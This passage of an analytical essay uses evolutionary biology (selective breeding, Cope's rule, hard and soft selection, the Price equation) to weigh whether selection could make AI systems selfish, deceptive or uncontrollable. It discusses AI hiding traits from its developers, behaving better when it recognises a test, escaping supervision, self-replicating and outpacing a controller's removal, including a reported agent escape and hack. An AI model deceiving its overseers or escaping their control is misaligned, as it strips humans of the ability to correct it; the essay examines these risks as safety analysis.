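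William Muir's experiment with laying hens shows how a breeder can select for an unwanted trait without meaning to. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may pick some that did well by driving their cagemates away from the food. Muir instead housed hens with their sisters and half-sisters, and kept or rejected each cage as a group. He reported in 1996 that yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year.

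Muir and James Craig later compared these birds with a commercial strain bred mainly for individual egg production. In cages of twelve, about 90% of the commercial hens died during the trial, compared with about 20% of Muir's. The strains also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting hens individually. Muir's cages also held relatives, so a gene that made hens gentler mostly helped birds that were likely to carry it too. Still, Muir and the commercial breeders both wanted eggs, and their birds treated one another very differently.

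A company could easily make the first kind of mistake with AI. If it keeps whichever sales agent closes the most deals, it may be keeping the one that takes other agents' customers. The company would do better to compare whole teams.

The main biological objection to Boudry and Friederich also rests on correlated response. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on what they call evolvable AI. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their objection. Farmers select for things like milk and wool, which don't affect how well farmers can control the animal, but AI companies select for intelligence, which may make an AI better at deceiving people and escaping from them.

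Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, and at greater length in a second version of the essay. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have been selecting chess computers for greater ability for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

The foxes partly support him, since Belyaev selected directly for a trait that makes animals easier to handle, and got it. But a chess program can only move pieces, so it can't show whether more able systems are harder to control. To find that out, we need to look at systems that can write code, use credentials and send messages, because their ability could help them escape.

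### Buyers and the public

Boudry and Friederich think competition can make a technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich make much the same argument about nuclear power, which critics once expected competition to make more dangerous. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

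Airline passengers, however, have good reason to choose the safer airline because their own lives are at risk. Buyers behave differently when someone else bears the harm. Motorists bought leaded petrol for decades because it made engines run better, and the lead poisoned people who had no say in the purchase. A firm that buys an AI to write persuasive advertising, or an army that buys one to choose targets, is more like the motorist than the passenger.

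Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whom Boudry quotes, argue that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers will select for the ability to do damage. Boudry answers that people are still doing the breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from human greed, not blind evolution. He adds that many breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs, which makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

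He is right that this isn't blind selection. But people who ask whether we can control AI usually want to know whether the public can get the AI it prefers, and the tobacco companies' control over cigarettes did not help smokers. Different breeders can also converge on a trait they all want. Customers may use AI for very different purposes and still all want it to beat their rivals' AI. Summarizing his paper with Friederich, Boudry says that even hostile governments want weapons that obey them. This is true, but while it may reassure those governments, it gives no reassurance to the people they would use the weapons against.

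In a separate exchange, philosophers debated what buyers of AI want. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. One way we might survive is if powerful AI systems have no goals that destroying us would serve. They doubt this, partly because of selection pressure. Some AI systems might be indifferent to humanity, but developers would be under strong pressure to build ones that are not. Companies want AI workers that pursue long-term goals on behalf of some people rather than others, and the authors expect such workers to come into conflict with people.

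In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) agrees that there is pressure against indifferent AI, but thinks it threatens us only if AI systems that are not indifferent would destroy us, which needs a separate argument. He adds that if buyers' wishes are strong enough to prevent indifferent AI, they should be much stronger against AI that wants to wipe out humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, answer his other three objections but not this one. But while defending their argument about power-seeking, they say an AI's wish to survive would be more dangerous if people constantly destroyed AI systems, replaced them with better models, and routinely frustrated their goals. Breeders treat the animals they reject in roughly the same way, but an AI, unlike the animals, might know what people were doing.

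Svarc's reversal works for outcomes that every buyer can see and would hate. It is weaker for harm to people other than the buyers. It also assumes that buyers can tell what an AI wants.

### Whether an AI could deceive its breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide any trait they would reject. But they say an AI must already be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They think a Darwinian explanation that included deception would require AI systems to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers ever pushing back effectively.

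This answers Hendrycks's claim about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't solve the problem of control. An AI could have a reason to hide any goal its makers would remove, including one that has nothing to do with itself, such as proving as many theorems as possible. Training might produce such a goal without selecting for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that if a deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, it would be little consolation that natural selection was not to blame.

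Boudry has since argued that today's models do not really deceive anyone. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread, even if the deceiver is a moth that doesn't know what its wing pattern does. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that a deployed language model doesn't benefit from deception in this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools people. He thinks it produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, in which people deceive one another.

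This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, where he says that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If they do, success at deception does affect what spreads. A deceptive model that goes undetected becomes the basis for its successors instead of being corrected, even if it has no wish to survive.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits how well tests can detect rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by looking at them and knowing nothing about genes.

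That's true, and breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Rare failures matter less with potatoes because a breeder can withdraw a bad variety. With AI, showing that a system meets even a simple target takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an assistant lies in fewer than one conversation in ten thousand, a developer needs about 30,000 independent test conversations with no lies. Those conversations also have to resemble real use, and an assistant that can recognise a test may behave better during it.

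### How AI could escape human selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a distinction much like Boudry and Friederich's. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An early example of the second kind is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and defences against them evolved there without anyone aiming to produce either.

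Both sides agree that an ecosystem of advanced AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. They think methods like this are slowly moving toward such an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. An agent that does badly on them leaves few descendants, however good it might be at surviving elsewhere.

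Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. A commenter on Boudry's later essay adds that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These events show that supervision can fail. But an escaped AI is beyond human selection only if its copies keep running without anyone's approval, meet Lewontin's conditions, and spread faster than people remove them. If each copy makes one more every week and defenders delete 60% of all copies, the total falls by a fifth each week. If defenders delete only 40%, it grows by a fifth. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need similar measurable thresholds, because otherwise they can't tell when a breeder scenario is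 turning into an ecosystem.

Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Antivirus companies have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks obedient AI systems would hunt down the feral ones. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so AI bred to be docile might stay fairly docile after it escaped.

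The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI depends on people. A parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live, and a feral AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity if people still ran the power stations. If machines could run them, the AI would no longer have that reason for restraint. The dogs are a better precedent, but how long their friendliness would last in the wild depends on whether it helps them survive there.

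People could also lose control of selection without any AI going feral, if they let AI systems choose their own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that an intelligent AI would plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, so it need not become selfish. They may be right, but the AI would then be doing the selecting, and its plans could still lead to outcomes people don't want.

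Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population whose members generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Each individual chooses between two actions, and only those whose choice suits that generation's conditions reproduce. For example, birds might nest either in a valley, where chicks survive dry years, or on a hill, where they survive wet ones. If 70% of years are dry, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members nest in the valley.

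Now suppose the birds can improve themselves but use a faulty test, which scores them best when 90% nest in the valley. Their scores rise as they approach 90%, and generating more variants only gets them to that wrong behaviour sooner. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a lineage at 90% typically grows about 14% less per generation than one at 70%, and after ten generations it is about a fifth of the size.

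In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because lineages with better behaviour outgrow the others. But it can do so because the right behaviour is, by definition, whatever makes a lineage grow. If people wanted an AI to be honest and used a faulty test of honesty, selection would correct the fault only if honest systems also spread faster.

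## Whether selection sets only a lower limit on trends

The negative-constraint reply holds only if selection sets a fixed minimum and leaves everything above it open. Palaeontologists have argued over a similar idea for half a century. The largest animals alive today are far bigger than any that lived 540 million years ago. Selection may have kept favouring larger size, or animals may have started out about as small as they could be, so that as they diversified, they could only become larger.

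### The case for a floor

In the nineteenth century the palaeontologist Edward Cope noticed that mammals had become much larger, on average, since the age of the dinosaurs. Biologists now call the tendency of animal groups to evolve toward larger size Cope's rule. Steven Stanley argued in 1973 that this trend can arise without large animals having a general advantage. He thought new groups usually start from small species, because large ones are too specialised to give rise to something very different. A group that starts smaller than the sizes that suit it has more room to grow than to shrink.

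Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about complexity in his book *Full House* (1996). Nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live by itself, so the descendants of the first cells could become more complex or stay as they were. Gould compared this to a drunk man who leaves a bar and staggers between its wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to take him toward the wall as toward the gutter, but he always ends up in the gutter because only the wall blocks his way. Bacteria are still everywhere, as we would expect if complexity had no general advantage.

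A floor on size can raise the average even if no lineage above the floor is more likely to grow than to shrink. Suppose many lineages start at the floor. In each period, every lineage has an even chance of moving one step up or one step down, except that a lineage at the floor stays there instead of moving down. After one period, the average has risen by half a step. After 100 periods, it is about 7.5 steps above the floor, and only about 8% of the lineages are at the floor.

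The rise slows as fewer lineages remain at the bottom, and after 400 periods the average has reached only about 15.5 steps. If there is instead no floor, but every lineage has a 60% chance of moving up, the average rises by a fifth of a step each period, reaching 20 steps after 100 periods and 80 after 400.

### Passive and driven trends

The biologist Daniel McShea calls a trend passive if it arises because variation spreads away from a boundary, and driven if change in one direction is more likely across the whole range. If average intelligence rose among primates because of a driven trend, we could expect most primate species to keep becoming more intelligent. If the trend was passive, a species as far from the minimum as ours would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

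McShea proposed three tests. The simplest uses the size of a group's smallest members. If even they become larger while the group is diversifying, the trend is probably driven. But McShea (1996) points out in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* that an unchanged minimum could accompany either a driven or a passive trend.

Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. Increases and decreases should be equally common in a passive trend, while increases should outnumber decreases in a driven one. The sample must come from well above the lower limit, because lineages close to it have little room to decrease. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports that McShea advised using only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above the average.

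The last test is for skew, a lopsided spread of values. If species spread upward from a lower limit on size, most will be small and a few will be large, forming a long upper tail. In a passive trend, a subgroup far out in this tail should not be skewed, because the limit is too far away to affect it. If such subgroups also have long upper tails, something is probably driving them upward.

Horse evolution shows why the comparisons need to cover a whole group. From 55 to 20 million years ago, horses weighed roughly 10 to 50 kilograms and did not clearly change in size. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same and others shrank. The only surviving genus happens to be large, so a line from the first horse to the last suggests steady growth. If the only survivor had been the dwarf horse *Nannippus*, nobody would have concluded that horses grew steadily.

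### Evidence on body size

North American mammals provide some of the best evidence of a driven trend. In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution* (1998), Alroy estimated the weights of 1,534 fossil species from the size of their teeth. Where he could, he matched each new species with an older one in the same genus that might have been its ancestor, which gave him 779 pairs. The younger species was larger in 442 pairs (56.7%) and was 9.1% heavier on average.

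This slight bias can add up. The two species in a pair first appeared about 2.6 million years apart on average, so the growth came to about 3.4% per million years. At that rate, a typical mammal would become almost nine times as heavy in 65 million years. Alroy calculated that growth within lineages was enough to explain the gradual rise in average weight.

The bias varied with size. It was close to zero among small mammals, and the smallest species stayed about as small as ever. The smallest mammals alive today, the Etruscan shrew and the bumblebee bat, weigh about two grams, and a smaller one would have trouble meeting its metabolic demands. Mammals therefore had both a lower limit on size and a driven trend, and the test of the minimum would have missed the trend.

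Growth within lineages doesn't explain the largest jump in Alroy's data either. In the last million years before the dinosaurs' extinction, 29 species of mammal averaged 150 grams. In the first million years afterwards, 33 species averaged about a kilogram. The data fit the idea that the loss of large dinosaurs left room for large mammals. Until then, competitors or predators may have kept mammals below a certain size.

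Small species are under-represented in the fossil record because small bones break more easily and collectors are more likely to overlook them. Lindholm and Close (2025), in *Persistent body size bias in the fossil record*, examined records of 3,638 North American mammal species and found that, for parts of the last 23 million years, large species are so over-represented that the skew is the reverse of that in living mammals. This is a serious problem for tests that use skew or the minimum, but less so for Alroy's pairs, since a constant bias would hide small species among older and younger species alike.

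Noel Heim and colleagues measured 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years, using illustrations in a 50-volume reference work. Stanford News (2015) quotes Heim as saying that these genera make up nearly 75% of all marine genera in the fossil record. According to *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), average body volume increased 150-fold. The largest volume increased more than 100,000-fold, while the smallest fell by less than a factor of ten. Random change from a small starting size could not reproduce this pattern.

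*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* objects that the data leave out many of the tiny animals that live between grains of sand, though it doesn't blame Heim's team for this. Leaving them out makes the minimum size uncertain and could make the average living animal seem larger than it is.

Even if the increase is real, it may not come from selection for size within populations. Heim and his colleagues found that most of it arose because classes of larger animals diversified more than classes of smaller ones. This can raise the average even if no lineage grows. Such a trend doesn't fit neatly into either of McShea's categories, and *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that his "driven" trends exclude those caused by differences in how often species split or die out. Similarly, if companies with aggressive sales software opened more branches than the others, customers would meet more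 aggressive software even though no company had changed its product.

Results for other groups are mixed. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs* found no overall trend in crocodiles and their extinct relatives, with as many episodes of growth as of shrinkage. *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* (2025) found that two of four groups of squid-like animals and their shelled relatives followed Cope's rule. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism* describes a size increase in one group of bryozoans, which are sea animals that live in colonies of tiny linked units. This increase is hard to explain by a small starting size, because the units of the earliest species were already larger than the average for the next 150 million years.

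Some of the disagreement is about what counts as following Cope's rule. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* (2023) says that directional size evolution is rare among vertebrates. It looked for a steady trend in turtles as a whole and found none. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025) found support for the rule in all four vertebrate classes it examined, but the pattern it reports is repeated bursts of fast size evolution in large species. A group could have such bursts in a few lineages without any steady trend in the rest.

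A lower limit therefore doesn't explain every trend, but selection doesn't always favour large size either. A study of mammals, *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, identified 417 separate episodes of directional change in size, including both increases and decreases. The ancestors of ten species of baleen whale became nearly 100 times as large in 7.6 million years, while those of the elephant shrews shrank more than 100-fold in 2.25 million years.

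### Complexity and limits from above

McShea's own research was on complexity, which he defines as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in a system. The parts do not have to work, so a wrecked car can be as complex as one that runs. He chose to study the backbone because its vertebrae are easy to compare with one another.

According to The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*, he measured the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals in six dimensions and compared them with those of their ancestors. The animals came from five groups, including squirrels, camels and whales, and Discover's *Onward and Upward?* puts the gap between ancestor and descendant at about 30 million years. In most pairs, the variation among the vertebrae had not changed significantly. In the rest, it had decreased as often as it had increased, which suggests that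 any trend was passive.

Limb types in aquatic arthropods, the group that includes crabs and trilobites, showed a different pattern. Their minimum complexity rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend, and the maximum later levelled off, which suggests an upper limit. McShea thought the evidence on animals in general was too thin to support any conclusion except "an emphatic agnosticism".

Larger studies have since complicated the result for backbones. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,136 living species and an evolutionary tree to estimate what the species' ancestors were like. Increases in complexity significantly outnumbered decreases. But skew within groups accounted for only about 25–32% of the total skew, so Li and colleagues concluded that the trend was mainly passive and partly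 driven. They measured complexity by counting the vertebrae in each region of the back, whereas McShea measured how much the vertebrae vary in shape.

A third possibility is that selection holds a trait near some intermediate value, as it does with human birth weight. Biologists often model this with an equation of the form

change in x = α(θ − x) + chance

where x is the trait, θ is the value toward which it tends to return, and α measures how strongly it does so. If α is 0.1, a lineage 20 points above θ can expect to lose 2 points in the next period, and a lineage 20 points below can expect to gain 2.

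*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019) tested seven models on the backbones of 35 living mammals and 15 of their extinct relatives. They included a random walk, a steady upward trend and several versions of the equation above. The random walk and the steady trend fitted worst. In the best model, θ changed twice, once in the ancestors of mammals and their closest extinct relatives, and again in the large group that includes rodents, whales and people. Between these changes, backbones stayed near a typical level of complexity.

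Reptiles seem to have evolved in much the same way. *Evolution of the reptile spine reveals independent trajectories to axial skeletal complexity* (Roberts and Head, 2026) studied 96 kinds of animal, most of them reptiles or birds, and also rejected the random walk in favour of shifting values of θ. Backbones with four distinct regions evolved from simpler ones at least four times independently, but the number of regions fell on the line leading to modern birds.

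If selection keeps lineages near θ, it sets an upper as well as a lower limit on complexity. It also produces a trend in any lineage that starts far from θ, and brings lineages with different starting points toward the same value, which is convergent optimisation. But the models can't establish that selection is responsible, because the way embryos develop might also make some values hard to leave.

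### Selection within a passive trend

Even if Gould were right about every group, selection could still do more than keep organisms above a floor. "Passive" describes the pattern across many lineages, and there can be a great deal of directional selection within each of them. For example, half of the lineages could be getting larger because large animals do better where they live, while the other half get smaller because small ones do better. Increases and decreases in size would then be equally common far from the floor, and McShea's test would rightly classify the trend as passive.

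A driven trend doesn't have to come from selection either. If an animal starts with ten identical pairs of legs, almost any change to one pair makes its legs more varied. Complexity can therefore increase in most lineages whether or not variety is useful.

Pale moths, for example, became common again when the air in English woods became cleaner. There was little lasting change over the whole period, but in every decade selection was pushing the moths to become darker or paler. Anyone who wanted dark moths in clean air, or pale ones in sooty air, would have had to work against selection.

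Fossils can therefore refute the claim that selection always pushes toward size or complexity, but they can't show that selection within a population has no effect above a minimum, as the negative-constraint reply requires. Testing that requires following one population from one generation to the next.

### What a fixed floor does to a population

Breeders predict the effect of selection over one generation with the formula

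R = h²S

S is the difference between a trait's average among the individuals that reproduce and its average in the whole population. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that offspring reliably inherit. If h² is 0.4, the offspring keep 40% of their parents' advantage.

Suppose the annual plant's seeds have an average cold tolerance of 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.4, and the winter kills every seed below 80. This fixed floor is two standard deviations below the average, so about 2.3% of the seeds die. The survivors average about 100.55, so the selection differential (S) is about 0.55 and the response to selection (R) is about 0.2.

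A lower limit by itself produces a trend within a population, even though every seed above 80 has the same chance of surviving the winter. Plants further above the limit have a smaller share of offspring that fall below it. If each plant has a single parent, about 9% of the offspring of a plant at 81 will fall below 80, compared with about 0.4% of the offspring of a plant at 110. Over several generations, selection therefore favours the lineages furthest above the limit.

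But the effect fades as the average rises, because fewer seeds die and S shrinks. If the standard deviation stays at 10, average tolerance rises by about 1.8 points in the first ten generations and takes about 190 generations to rise by ten points. By then the cold kills about one seed in 700, and the average rises by less than 0.02 points per generation.

Suppose height in the same plants has the same average, standard deviation and heritability, and the plants grow in a dense patch where the taller half shade out the shorter half. The survivors average about 108, so S is about 8 and the next generation averages 103.2. The height a plant needs to survive, which was the old average, also rises by 3.2 points. This is a moving floor, because it depends on how rivals perform. The average rises by 3.2 points in each generation for as long as heritable variation lasts, so after ten generations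 it has risen by 32. The Illinois maize breeders also kept only the best of each generation, and selection was still changing their maize after a hundred generations.

Plants don't evolve to be taller forever, because a taller stem takes more resources to grow and falls over more easily. At some height these disadvantages cancel the benefit of extra light, and selection keeps the plants there. Every plant then puts resources into a tall stem that gives it no more light than a short one would if all the others were short too. An upper limit stops the trend, but not necessarily at a level that is good for anyone.

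A fixed floor can also stop a decline. Suppose harmful mutations lower the plants' average cold tolerance by 0.1 points each generation. The average will settle about 24 points above the floor, where winter kills just enough seeds to offset the mutations. If the mutations lower it by 1 point each generation instead, the average will settle about 11 points above the floor, and the cold will kill about 13% of the seeds every year.

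### Hard and soft selection

The population geneticist Bruce Wallace named much the same difference in the late 1960s. In hard selection, whether an individual survives depends on its own qualities and the environment, regardless of how many others there are or what they are like. In soft selection, only a limited number of individuals can survive, and the best of those available do. A driving test is like hard selection because everyone who drives well enough passes, while a competition for ten scholarships is like soft selection because the ten best applicants win.

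Soft selection isn't necessarily gentle, because it continues to reward any advantage over rivals even after a population far exceeds a fixed standard, when hard selection has almost no further effect. Hard selection can, however, destroy a whole population if a winter is cold enough, whereas soft selection always leaves as many survivors as there are places.

How fast soft selection changes a trait depends on how much that trait affects who wins. Suppose half the plants still die in each generation, but mostly through bad luck, so the correlation between height and success is only 0.1. R then falls from 3.2 to about 0.3, slightly more than the fixed floor produced in its first generation. But after 190 generations at that rate, the average would have risen by about 60 points, compared with ten for the fixed floor.

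One strain can also come to outnumber another without anything dying. Suppose two strains start out equal in number and have unlimited room, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 5%. After a century the slower strain is about 130 times as numerous as when it started, but the faster one outnumbers it by about 105 to one. Whether this matters depends on what we want. If the slower strain consists of honest AI systems and the faster one of dishonest systems, a person who only needs some honest systems to exist could be satisfied, but someone whom dishonest systems might harm would have to worry.

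### Which kind of floor AI systems face

People's freedom to choose an AI system's traits depends on whether the system survives by meeting a fixed standard or by beating its rivals. Under a fixed standard, they have considerable freedom to choose among the traits that meet it, provided that some of those are traits they want. But when systems must beat their rivals, a system that can survive with a disadvantageous trait today may not survive with it after its rivals improve.

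A single AI system may face either kind, and its developers have a lot of influence over which. A company that releases any model that passes its safety test sets a fixed floor. If it trains ten models and keeps the one with the highest score, it makes them compete. Unless developers set a pass mark for training, gradient descent also continues as long as a small change would improve the score. If the score is a poor measure of what people want, that extra training can do harm.

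The same choice exists among the parts of a system that maintains itself. The data centre drained its river because the AI copied its longest-lasting racks, which drew the most water. Suppose instead that the AI retires every rack after five years and copies one chosen at random from those that reached that age. A rack that could have lasted ten years now has no advantage over one that could have lasted six. The settings will still shift a little toward using more water, as cold tolerance did, but the shift will fade once nearly all racks last five years.

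Petillo's claim that parts focused on growth have an advantage therefore depends on how parts get replaced. It is true when parts compete for limited hardware or when some can make more copies of themselves than others, but not when every part that passes a test gets the same number of copies. Petillo and Ellen would reply that no one can enforce such a rule indefinitely and that parts will eventually find ways around it, but that is a claim about the controller rather than about selection.

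Competing companies are mostly like the plants in the dense patch. They do have to cover their costs, which is a fairly fixed requirement, and many can meet it while a market is growing quickly. But when growth slows, a company has to take new customers from its rivals. Investors may also abandon a profitable company for a more profitable one. Even so, competition may put little pressure on a particular trait. If customers can't tell which assistant is more honest, or hardly care, honesty will affect a company's success only through what it costs to provide.

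Laws can add a fixed floor to this competition. If every company must pass the same safety test, none can gain customers by failing it. But such a law gives companies no reason to do better than the test requires. If extra safety is expensive, most will stay close to the minimum, as the plants did when mutations were lowering their cold tolerance, and more will fail the test as the pressure to cut costs grows. If a government bought only from the safest company, companies would have to keep improving their safety to win its contracts. A moving floor like this can serve people's aims when people decide what is selected for, as Muir did when he kept whole cages of hens that lived together peacefully.

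Self-sustaining machines, in Ellen's sense, would have no customers or regulators. At first they might have to meet only a fixed minimum, repairing and replacing themselves faster than they wear out. While energy and materials were plentiful, a slow-growing population could survive beside a fast-growing one, but the plenty would not last long if any population grew quickly. Machines that used a millionth of the available energy and doubled in number every year would need all of it within 20 years. From then on, a population could expand only if others shrank, and those that used energy for anything other than expansion, including protecting people, would be at a disadvantage.

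This growth would eventually reach a limit too, since machines that expand too fast may run short of spare parts or overheat. But machines can tolerate more heat than people can, so selection against overheating might not begin until everyone was dead.

This argument assumes rivals. A single system that controlled all the energy and factories could decide how many copies of each part to make and keep its growth below the limit of its resources. Selection from outside would then set only a fixed lower limit. The system would still have to keep its parts from competing with one another by detecting and removing any that made more copies than it allowed.

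## Whether error correction can hold selection back

A single AI that has to find and remove its own overactive parts is much like an animal whose body has to suppress tumours. Petillo and Ellen think no controller can do this indefinitely, and this claim is the fifth of Petillo's nine steps. To test it, we need to know how fast selection changes a population and how fast a controller can undo the change.

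### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who taught himself population genetics, published an equation for the first of these in 1970. In its simplest form it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Relative fitness is the number of copies a variant leaves, divided by the average number. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. We calculate it by multiplying each individual's difference from the average in one quantity by its difference from the average in the other, then averaging the products.

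Suppose half the racks in the data centre draw 10 litres of cooling water a minute and half draw 12, so the average is 11. The AI builds nine new 10-litre racks for every ten existing ones, and eleven new 12-litre racks for every ten existing ones, so their relative fitnesses are 0.9 and 1.1. The 12-litre racks are 1 litre above average in water use and 0.1 above average in fitness, and the 10-litre racks are below average by the same amounts, so the covariance between water use and fitness is 0.1. The new racks will draw an average of 11.1 litres a minute.

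If all the racks had drawn the same amount of water, or the AI had built equal numbers of each kind, the average would have stayed at 11 litres. Because the covariance multiplies the differences in water use and numbers built, shrinking both reduces the rise by more than shrinking either one alone. If both were a hundredth of the size, the average would rise by only a hundred-thousandth of a litre.

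The simple form assumes that copies are like their originals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the full equation, which adds a second term for any average change between an original and its copies. Mutation usually contributes to this term, and so does repair. If the AI set each new rack to draw 0.1 litres less than the rack it was modelled on, the second term would be −0.1 and the average would stay at 11. A controller can therefore hold selection back by keeping variation small or by correcting the effects of selection as fast as they appear.

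### Copies that cannot evolve

The first of these methods can be extremely effective. Perry Metzger had predicted that selection would continue wherever competitors with heritable traits shared limited resources. Yudkowsky (2007) replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, using Price's equation to ask how much selection there would be. Companies compete and go bankrupt, but a spin-off has a different chief executive and soon stops resembling its parent. If the resemblance lasts only four generations, selection can't build on anything older than that. DNA passes from parent to child with about one error in 100 million letters, so a useful gene lasts long enough to spread and for other genes to build on it.

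The time it needs comes from a formula in Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*:

generations to spread = 2 ln N / s

Here N is the size of the population and s is the variant's advantage. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the formula gives the 768 generations that Ellen quotes. It includes a factor of 2 because a variant takes about (ln N)/s generations to grow from one copy to a large share of the population, and its rival takes about as long to disappear. Making the population ten times as large adds only about 150 generations.

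Yudkowsky's other example is a machine that builds copies of itself atom by atom. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the building instructions so that changing one bit would scramble all of them. A machine with damaged instructions could then build nothing, and a machine assembled incorrectly would still pass on the original instructions.

Some assembly errors might get through anyway. A robot arm that lacks one atom might build arms that lack the same atom, much as a prion, a misfolded protein, makes other proteins misfold. Yudkowsky imagines an error of this kind that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. By his formula, the error would take about 73,000 years to spread through 100,000 devices, and it would have only a two in 100 million chance of spreading at all.

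This is the kind of hardware variation Ellen worries about. Yudkowsky made up the tiny advantage for illustration. If the error sped up copying by 3% instead, 768 generations would take about nine days. So encrypted instructions are a strong defence only if errors outside them have little effect on copying. Engineers would have to establish this for each machine.

A commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky's conditions are for evolving something complicated, which a disaster might not require. If each device has a circuit that stops it from copying itself after a while, one heritable failure of that circuit would be enough to start unlimited growth.

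AI models can already be copied exactly, because a model is a file. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that reproduces by copying its file cannot evolve. To make evolution possible, he had each of his tiny language models write out a program, which a computer then ran to train the next model. Mistakes in the program were the mutations. In a population of 100, the starting model copied its program exactly only 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations, the surviving models did so 92% of the time.

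Selection had favoured better copying, which leaves less variation for selection to act on later. Hintze expects this to be common, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. He adds that a language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its own mutation rate to zero. That would stop new variants from arising, though the fittest existing variants could still take over.

Hintze's models were worse at keeping information that selection did not act on. One line carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that had no effect on which models reproduced. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated. In another line, which he selected only for skill at a simple catching game, mutations damaged part of the copying machinery. An AI's honesty could decay in the same way if selection did not act on it, as the eyes of cave fish may have done.

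### A model of growth and removal

Exact copying would be enough to hold selection back if an AI only copied itself. But the fully autonomous AI that Ellen describes also learns, so it keeps writing new code, and the controller has to remove the unwanted parts afterwards.

Let x be the number of unwanted parts. New ones arise at a rate u, the existing ones multiply at a rate g, and the controller removes them at a rate c. While they are rare,

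change in x per day = u + (g − c)x

If c is greater than g, x settles at u/(c − g), where removal balances new arrivals and growth. If g is greater than c, x keeps growing until the unwanted parts run out of room.

Suppose an AI has a billion parts, ten new unwanted ones arise each day, and they multiply by 5% a day. The outcome then depends on the controller:

| Share removed each day | Number of unwanted parts |
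|---|---|
| 15% | settles at 100 |
| 7% | settles at 500 |
| 5.1% | settles at 10,000 |
| 4% | reaches a billion in about 3.8 years |
| none | reaches a billion in about 10 months |

Growth would slow down as the unwanted parts filled the system, so the last two times are a little too short. The sharp change between 5.1% and 4% matters more, because a controller near that boundary could seem to work for years and then lose control when the unwanted parts became slightly fitter.

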